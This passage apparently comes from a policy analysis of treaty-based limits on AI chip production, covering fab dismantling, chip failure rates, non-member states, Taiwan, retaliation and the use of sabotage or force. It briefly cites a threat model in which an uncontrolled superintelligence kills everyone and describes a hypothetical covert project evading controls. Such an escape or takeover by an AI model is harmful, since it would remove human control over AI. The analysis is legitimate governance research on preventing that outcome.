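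This would leave two gaps. A few accelerators don't use HBM, and a plant could also make processor dies and store them until it could get HBM. At 1,000 wafers a month, the small 5 nm-class plant could store 360,000 good dies in a year. If the halt then collapsed, the owner would still need 1.8 million HBM stacks to use them all, but would not have to wait four months for the first processors.

Paragraph 2 binds only members. If a state outside the agreement keeps its plants running, or a member refuses all access, other governments have to fall back on denial, sanctions or force.

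### Ending accelerator production or dismantling the industry

A complete ban on new AI chips would be simpler to enforce than a limit. Scher and colleagues mention it as an alternative if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. With no legal production, any newly made accelerator would be proof of a violation, and nobody could divert chips from an approved order. But people would lose the benefits of using new chips for permitted purposes, and inspectors would still have to check that the plants made only other products.

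The ban would take years to reduce the world's computing power. If a quarter of all accelerators failed each year, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 12 million after five years and 3 million after ten. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would immediately lose their main source of growth.

Some people want to go further and destroy the means of production. In the discussion of AI 2040, one participant proposed that China and America's allies destroy many existing chips, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for building them, and disperse the teams so that their knowledge is lost. The main attraction is a much longer breakout time. How much else the world would lose depends on what governments destroyed:

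| Equipment removed | Best accelerators still possible | Effect on other products |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for HBM and accelerator packaging | Designs without HBM | Small |
| All EUV machines | 7 nm-class, like Nvidia's A100 | New phones and PCs return to roughly 2018 technology |
| All EUV and immersion DUV machines | Far slower than the V100 | New chips return to about the generation in the first iPhone |

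To enforce a strict training limit, governments would also have to remove thousands of immersion lithography machines, which would affect nearly every maker of phones, computers and modern cars. The least disruptive dismantling would therefore do the least to limit training.

The scenario team replied that dismantling might be as good as its own plan, but raised the problem of hidden chips. In its hypothetical, a covert project has 100,000 accelerators in 2040, after the rest of the world has learned to live without them. Talks on restarting AI safely have stalled, while the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. If governments had destroyed all but 500,000 other accelerators, the project would own a sixth of those that remained.

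Whether the hidden project would become more powerful depends on how fast its chips failed. If it lost a quarter of them each year and could not replace them, about 5,600 would still work after ten years. A tenfold gain in efficiency would make these worth 56,000 of the original chips, fewer than the project started with. A hundredfold gain would make them worth 560,000. Under the team's range of assumptions, the project could therefore either weaken or grow several times stronger. A reserve of unused spares or a small secret plant would help it considerably.

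People also disagree about what makes a hidden project dangerous. If the fear is that one country will dominate the others, the danger depends on that country's share of the remaining chips, and the reply is strong. MIRI fears that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, so it would worry about the 100,000 chips however many others existed. On that view, the reply counts against dismantling mainly if the destroyed chips could have helped detect the project or defend against it.

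### States outside the agreement

No treaty is likely to include every country. In defending the draft treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it could still work if members controlled the chips, the plants that make them and remote access to computing power. Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would gradually fail. They could rent computing power from members, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip or provide training for prohibited research anywhere.

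The team would offer outsiders reasons to join, such as access to the coalition's data centres, technical assistance and a share of the monitoring costs. Those that refused would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on materials. But the team insists that countries with very large numbers of AI chips must be members. It thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were members, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

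It also concedes that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint, and that researchers might move to countries without restrictions. Companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Outsiders might also find algorithms that need far fewer chips, though the team expects this to take many years in a country short of computing power.

Waiting for chips outside the agreement to fail would be a slow remedy. If a country outside it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and lost a quarter of its remaining chips each year, it would still have about 24,000 after five years. Those could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. The coalition would have to either persuade such a country to join or find another way to stop the computation.

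Taiwan is a harder case, because its disputed status leaves its place in the treaty unclear. The team counts it among the key participants, but Article VI sets a presumption of refusal for equipment sales to "entities outside a Party State". If that phrase covered Taiwan, ASML could not normally sell machines to TSMC. If the treaty instead treated Taiwan as part of China, Taiwan's government would reject it. A special arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections could solve the legal problem. But many Taiwanese regard the world's need for TSMC as protection against an invasion, and a treaty that limited TSMC's output would weaken that protection.

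Large countries can also retaliate. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of magnets. Beijing has already condemned the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A coalition without China would have to expect similar restrictions, and its members might disagree about how long to endure them.

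Exclusion also gives a country a reason to build its own supply. This objection is strongest for China, which already has much of what it would need. It is weak for nearly every other country, because one starting from nothing would need decades and would still have to buy its first machines from someone. MIRI's argument is therefore persuasive if the coalition includes China, but much less so if it does not.

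### Sabotage and force

The draft treaty allows members to act against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who appears to be moving towards superintelligence. The MIRI team describes members starting with sanctions, then using cyber operations and seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy hardware or an entire project, while trying to limit harm to others. Scher and colleagues hope that the threat would usually be enough. They want chips concentrated in known data centres partly so that members could disable them there.

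The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but neither is very encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran's programme survived repeated sabotage. In Iraq, the bombing of the Osiraq reactor pushed the nuclear programme into secrecy, which made it harder to monitor.

Force against a chip plant would carry further risks. Scher and colleagues argue that members could shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, but a fab employs hundreds or thousands of civilians and stores toxic gases. China, a nuclear-armed state, might respond to an attack on a plant in Shanghai by striking TSMC or American data centres. Even a successful operation could end the agreement if other members thought the evidence was poor. The MIRI team warns that governments unsure they could stop a forbidden project might join the race instead.

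The evidence could easily be wrong. In the earlier satellite example, analysts flagged about ten ordinary sites along with the one secret fab. Because an inspection can correct such a mistake and an attack cannot, governments would have good reason to demand an inspection first, and to treat refusal as grounds for tighter sanctions before considering harsher measures.

Attacking a plant also does nothing about the chips it has already delivered. Chips from even a small plant's first month of production could be used to exceed a strict training limit within days, so once production had begun, the data centre using them would be a more urgent target than the plant. Destroying the plant would gain the most time while it was still under construction, when outsiders would have the least proof of what it would make.
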